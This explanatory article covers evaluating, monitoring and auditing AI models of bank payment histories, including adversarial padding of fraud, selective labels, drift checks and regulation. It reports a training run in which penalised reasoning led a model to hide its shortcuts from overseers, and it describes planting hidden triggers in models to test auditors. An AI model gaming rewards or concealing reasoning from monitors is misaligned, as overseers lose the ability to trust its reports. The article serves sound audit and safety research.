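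Red-teamers could use a generative event model to produce ordinary-looking payments and place them around a fraudulent one. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) similarly uses a generator to write harmless fragments and inserts them into the recorded behavior of malicious programs, in a way meant to keep the malware working. Detection rates fell for the attacked models. In a payment test, the thief must still get the goods after the extra payments are added.

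Realistic changes to an event history can alter fewer predictions. In the default data, Fursov and colleagues replaced transactions with ones suggested by a masked model, which changed 22% of predictions. Replacements chosen by gradient changed 33%, though they also altered more transactions per history. The detector caught the gradient-based changes with 95% accuracy but did no better than guessing on the others. An evaluator who uses only the strongest attack may therefore miss a weaker one that the detector can't catch.

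Generated histories can also differ from real ones in ways that affect a test. When Kozaczuk and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write 100,000 purchase histories, purchases were more concentrated on popular items than in either of their real datasets. EventGPT's simulations also match individual customers poorly. A bank can train a classifier to tell generated histories from real ones. If the classifier does much better than chance, it has found differences that a fraud model might also detect.

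The generator should not share its pretrained network with the fraud model. If that network wrongly treats some fraud pattern as normal, the generator will rate the pattern as realistic and the fraud head will give it a low score, so neither will flag it. A separately trained generator reduces this risk, but it still learns mostly from honest customers. The test therefore has to start from confirmed frauds and use the generator only to fill in the payments around them.

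## Evaluating and monitoring the model in use

Red-teamers look for failures that someone could cause on purpose. A bank also needs to know how often its model is wrong about ordinary customers, before release and every month afterwards.

Testers can ask a chatbot any question, but the people or language models that grade its answers may disagree. A bank can check an event model's predictions without graders, by seeing whether a borrower defaulted or a cardholder disputed a payment, but it has to wait for these outcomes. If it counts defaults over six months, then on December 1 it has complete outcomes only for loans it made by the end of May. Its October loans look safe because those borrowers have had little time to miss a payment. The bank also learns outcomes only for the loans and payments it allowed.

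### Loans the bank declined

Suppose a lender received 1,000 applications last year and its old model approved 600. The lender now works out which 600 a new event model would have approved:

| Approved by | Applicants | Would default if given a loan | Does the lender know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 500 | 15 | Yes |
| Old model only | 100 | 15 | Yes |
| New model only | 100 | 25 | No |
| Neither | 300 | 95 | No |

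Of the 600 actual loans, 30 defaulted, a rate of 5%. The new model would have approved 500 of those borrowers, of whom 15 defaulted, so it seems to cut the rate to 3%. But it would also have approved 100 people whom the old model declined, and 25 of them would have defaulted. That makes the new model's rate 40 in 600, or 6.7%, which is worse than the old model's 5%. The new model is better only if fewer than 15 of those 100 people would default, and the lender has no outcomes for them.

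*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) traces the formal statement of this "selective labels" problem to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues measured its size with data from the online lender Monedo, which had approved some loans at random. When they judged models only on ordinary approved loans, their estimates of ROC-AUC were typically off by 0.123. Giving more weight to the approved loans that most resembled the whole pool of applicants didn't help, as the typical error was then 0.128.

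A Bayesian method cut the error to 0.011. It gives each declined applicant a provisional probability of default, repeatedly simulates outcomes from those probabilities, and averages the results over both approved and declined applicants. In the example, a provisional probability of 25% for the 100 unknown applicants gives the right answer, 6.7%. If the model supplying the probabilities rated those applicants at 3%, the method would return the misleading 3%. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, using even badly distorted probabilities was better than ignoring declined applicants.

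Checks on declined applicants can be circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small-business lending in Malaysia, applies a scorecard built on approved borrowers to 264 rejected applicants. The scorecard rated none of them low-risk, which the study takes as a sign that the rejections were justified. Without repayment data, the result shows only that the scorecard matches the earlier decisions.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection with a "shadow variable", something that predicts repayment but had no influence on approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found no usable one in a German bank's records of 9,780 applications, which led to 4,000 loans and 169 defaults. Bücker argues that this is to be expected, because a lender trying to avoid defaults will already use any characteristic that predicts them.

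Random approvals are more dependable. If the lender approved 200 applicants at random from those that only the new model accepts, it would expect about 50 defaults, give or take 6, compared with 30 at the break-even point. That would be enough to show whether these applicants default too often to be profitable, but the lender would have to accept some bad loans. A fraud team can similarly let through one in every hundred flagged payments at random and count each as a hundred when it estimates false alarms.

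### Time, calibration and subgroups

Testing against known outcomes can still give misleading results if the test period is too similar to the training period. In the public bank data that Burakov used for EventGPT, the share of clients buying one product in a given month fell from 0.56% in February 2022 to 0.16% in January 2023. A head that kept predicting the February rate would have predicted 3.5 times the actual rate in January. Its ROC-AUC might not change, because ROC-AUC depends only on how the model ranks clients.

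A separate calibration test would catch this. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the borrowers it rates at a 5% risk of default actually default. Lenders need calibration as well as a good ranking if they use the predicted risk to set interest rates or decide how much money to hold against losses.

An average error rate can hide a group for which the model does much worse. A fraud model that wrongly flags 2% of honest payments overall may flag 1% for nine in ten customers and 11% for the rest. Measuring such gaps takes many cases. EventGPT's test data contain only 132 purchases of the rarest product, and Burakov found that refitting the head on another sample of training rows changed the ROC-AUC for that product by up to 0.07. With so few positives, a ROC-AUC gap of 0.05 between men and women could be noise.

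### What the public benchmarks measure

*EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues, 2024), the main public comparison of models for event histories, tested nine models on ten datasets. It tuned each model on each dataset with up to 210 training runs, then retrained the model 20 times with the best settings so that one lucky run couldn't decide the ranking. The top three models all used a GRU, a type of recurrent network. On the bank data, a GRU trained from scratch reached 0.827 and a transformer 0.821. The comparison includes no large pretrained payment model.

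A small baseline network that received only aggregated events came within 5% of the best score on five of the seven datasets of real event histories. These percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, because guessing already gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5. On Taobao's shopping data, the baseline scored 0.659 and the best models 0.713. The difference is less than 8% of the best score, but a quarter of the best models' gain over guessing.

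Osin and colleagues also shuffled the events in each test history, leaving the last one in place. The GRU lost 0.1% of its score on the bank data and at most 4.5% on any real event dataset, compared with 47–76% on time series and a simulated pendulum. A model could therefore do well on these event benchmarks even if it couldn't tell whether a one-euro charge came before or after a large purchase.

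The bank data come from the Multimodal Banking Dataset (MBD), of which EventGPT's dataset is a 10% sample. Its labels record whether a client takes up each of four products in a given month. Published scores on MBD are hard to compare because researchers use different parts of it. Palagin lists 781,000 clients and 156 million events, while *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data* (2025) lists 1.5 million sequences with an average of 313 events. The scores for CoLES, the embedding method that matches parts of one client's history, show how much the setup matters:

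| Source | Setup | Mean ROC-AUC of CoLES |
|---|---|---|
| Palagin | Frozen embedding, linear head | 0.703 |
| Burakov | Frozen embedding, logistic head, 10% sample | 0.771–0.772 |
| MBD's original paper, as Burakov reports it | Full dataset | 0.773 |
| Osin and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 0.826 |

These scores for one method span 0.12, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the nine models in *EBES*. Outsiders can learn very little from a developer's reported score of 0.80 on MBD unless the developer also describes the setup.

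MBD also has no labels for fraud or financial distress. *FINESSE* (2026) describes a simulated alternative that covers fraud, missed payments and account balances. Simulated fraud is useful for comparing methods, but a model can score well on it by learning the simulator's rules.

Neither benchmark can test the models that banks use. Revolut could train PRAGMA's architecture on MBD, but that would test only the design, because the deployed weights can't process another bank's codes. Outsiders therefore depend on the figures companies publish, which are mostly gains in ranking. A bank could also publish calibration by month and error rates by group without releasing its model. Starling Bank will soon have the opportunity, since Burakov notes that in 2027 it plans to deploy a model trained on 15 billion transactions.

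### Monitoring without written reasoning

Because outcomes take months, a bank also needs earlier signs of trouble. The simplest is a change in the inputs. Credit teams often measure it with the population stability index, which sums

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over all categories. If online payments rise from 30% to 40% of the total, the index is 0.10 × 0.288 + (−0.10) × (−0.154) = 0.044. By convention, anything below 0.1 counts as stable. Even a crude check of this kind would have caught the missing January transactions in EventGPT's data. But if one-euro test charges rise from 0.01% of payments to 0.05%, the index is only 0.0006, although a fivefold increase could mean a wave of fraud.

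Embeddings can reveal changes in combinations of fields that no single count captures. A monitoring team could train a classifier to tell this month's embeddings from last year's, and investigate if the classifier succeeds. For the version of EventGPT trained on aligned windows, it would probably succeed every month, because the model receives the time since each client's first event, which grows for every client. Burakov warns that what the model learned about calendar time may stop holding after the training period.

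With a linear head, the team can at least check whether the change affects the score. If the average embedding moves by Δ, the average log-odds move by *u*·Δ. A value near zero means the average score has barely changed, which is reassuring only if the customers' real risk has barely changed too.

Another signal from a next-event model is the probability *p* it assigned to what a customer just did. The measure is −ln *p*, the same quantity as the training loss. High values are normal for complete events because the losses of their tokens add up. EventGPT's average loss is about 1.02 per token, so an event of eight tokens has a loss of roughly 8, or a probability of about 1 in 3,500. An alarm therefore has to compare each event with what is usual for that customer. A purchase somewhere new should set it off more easily for someone who shops in the same three places than for someone who travels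 for work.

Burakov could not test whether low likelihood works as a fraud alarm, and it may work worst on the best-known kind of fraud. If the training data contain many stolen cards, the model may learn that a large purchase often follows a one-euro charge at the same shop. The charge would then raise the probability the model assigns to the €899 purchase on the invented card, which would weaken the alarm. Unfamiliar fraud should stand out more, but so should honest customers who have just moved house or had a child.

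SAE features could also trigger alarms. A bank might track how often a "card testing" feature is active across all its customers. It could also track the SAE's reconstruction error, which should rise when activations stop resembling those the SAE was trained on. Alarm thresholds would need to be strict, because 3,072 features, each with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, would produce about 31 false alarms a day. For a known pattern, a probe or a written rule is probably better, given how poorly the SAE code did on the first 48 hours of hospital stays. To justify SAE alarms, a bank could replay data from past months and count the real problems the alarms would have caught before the simpler checks did.

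Overseers of chatbots can also monitor written reasoning, but it can mislead them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have seen an improvement. Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

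Payment models still lose something by not producing text, because reasoning that developers don't reward or penalize can reveal problems that a score can't. The Google result is a warning mainly for banks that add text back. WeChat Pay's merchant-risk model, for example, writes a rationale that reviewers can check. If developers rewarded the model for rationales that reviewers liked, it could learn to omit the factors they object to while still relying on them.

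### Descriptions of a history

Another way to reintroduce language is to align embeddings with text, as Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues (2025) did at Sber in *LATTE*. For each client, a program computes statistics such as the share of active days and the main merchant categories. A language model turns these into a short description, and a second model converts the description into a vector. Training then pulls the client's event embedding toward the vector of their own description and away from the vectors of other clients' descriptions.

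The text improved predictions, as these results for four kinds of input show:

| Input | Leaving the bank (ROC-AUC) | Age group (accuracy) | Gender (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.772 | 0.432 | 0.644 |
| Event embedding before alignment (CoLES) | 0.841 | 0.644 | 0.882 |
| Event embedding after alignment | 0.847 | 0.657 | 0.891 |
| Aligned embedding plus description | 0.869 | 0.665 | 0.900 |

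Fadeev and colleagues checked the descriptions by having another language model extract the statistics from 200 of them per dataset. The share of active days appeared in over 90% of descriptions, and at least 92% of those mentions were correct. The top merchant category appeared in only 25–38% of descriptions, but every mention was correct.

This is good evidence that the text matches the statistics, but it is no evidence about what the event model computed, because the language model never receives the event model's activations. If someone replaced the event model with an untrained network, every description would stay the same. In the gender column, the descriptions alone predict gender only weakly, while the event embedding predicts it well, so a compliance officer could read hundreds of harmless summaries without learning that the embedding encodes gender.

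A language model's description of the raw history has the same limitation. It may describe the customer accurately even if the score depends on something else. A bank can test any such text by asking a reader to use it to predict how an edit to the history will change the score. For example, if the text attributes a low risk score to a regular salary, removing the salary payments should raise the score. The reader should also predict these changes better than someone who has only the history.

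A more direct approach is to give a language model the activations themselves. For text models, researchers have trained language models called "activation oracles" to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' answers can at least change when the inspected model changes, and researchers have tested their accuracy on models whose flaws they already know.

### Planting a flaw to test the audit

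If auditors examine a bank's model and find nothing, the model may be sound or their tools may be weak. To help tell which, one team can train a defect into a model and another can try to find it without knowing what it is. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which auditors identified a language model's hidden objective with tools that included sparse autoencoders.

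They suspected that such tests were too easy, because developers usually add the flaw to a finished model through brief, narrow training. They therefore gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk in seven ways and tuned the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This produced 61 models, and they also trained 96 "students", which picked up a quirk by imitating a flawed model's answers.

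Activation oracles identified the quirk at very different rates:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk built into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitation of a directly trained model, average | 16.3% |
| Imitation of a model that got the quirk from preference training added afterwards | 6.0% |

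In the study by Szablewski and colleagues, the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the model family and the tool. Diluting the quirk's training data with unrelated text made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about equally hard in four. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The study covers only trivial quirks in models of about a billion parameters, but it is strong evidence that an audit's performance on one planted flaw does little to predict its performance on the next.

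EventGPT is convenient for such a test because it is open and quick to train. Researchers could plant a flaw that raises a client's predicted chance of buying a product whenever two transactions of a certain kind are exactly 23 days apart, although actual purchases in the data would be unrelated to that interval. A flaw based on a single code would be too easy to find, since auditors could try every token in the vocabulary.

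The researchers would then plant the same flaw in several ways. They could fine-tune a finished model on false labels, include altered histories in pretraining from the start, or train a clean network to copy a flawed one's scores. The flat decoder that Burakov trained for comparison could serve as a second architecture. The flaw should have an equally strong effect in every version, for example raising the log-odds by 1.0 when the 23-day pattern is present, and each version should be as accurate as a clean model on ordinary clients.

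Auditors would receive both flawed and clean models and would have to name the pattern in each flawed model and the direction of its effect. The clean models are essential because without them, an auditor who finds something suspicious in every model would get a perfect score. To test whether access to the model's internals helps, one group could use only edited histories and another, with the same computing budget, could also use probes and SAEs. The test would need at least twenty flawed models. Even with twenty, if auditors solved 14, the 95% range for their true success rate would run from about 48% to 85%.

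### Rules for banks

US regulators replaced their main guidance on checking bank models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes the 2011 version and should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, describes the new approach as risk-based. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

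The guidance covers other kinds of AI but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Among payment models, EventGPT is technically generative because it can write future transactions, but a bank might use it only to compute a score. PRAGMA produces similar scores, though its developers did not train it to continue a history. It would make little sense to treat the two differently when they do the same job. Regulators may address such cases later, since they plan to request information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

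The EU's AI Act is binding, and its duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring apply from December 2, 2027. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can interpret its output correctly and override it. The Act doesn't prescribe probes, SAEs or any other particular tool.

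Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom a lender will use the system. Records of approved loans alone may not meet this requirement, because the lender will also score the kinds of applicants it used to decline. Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and keep its logs for a suitable period of at least six months. A lender like Nubank, which waits half a year to learn whether a customer has defaulted, would need to keep logs for longer than six months to compare most scores with their outcomes.
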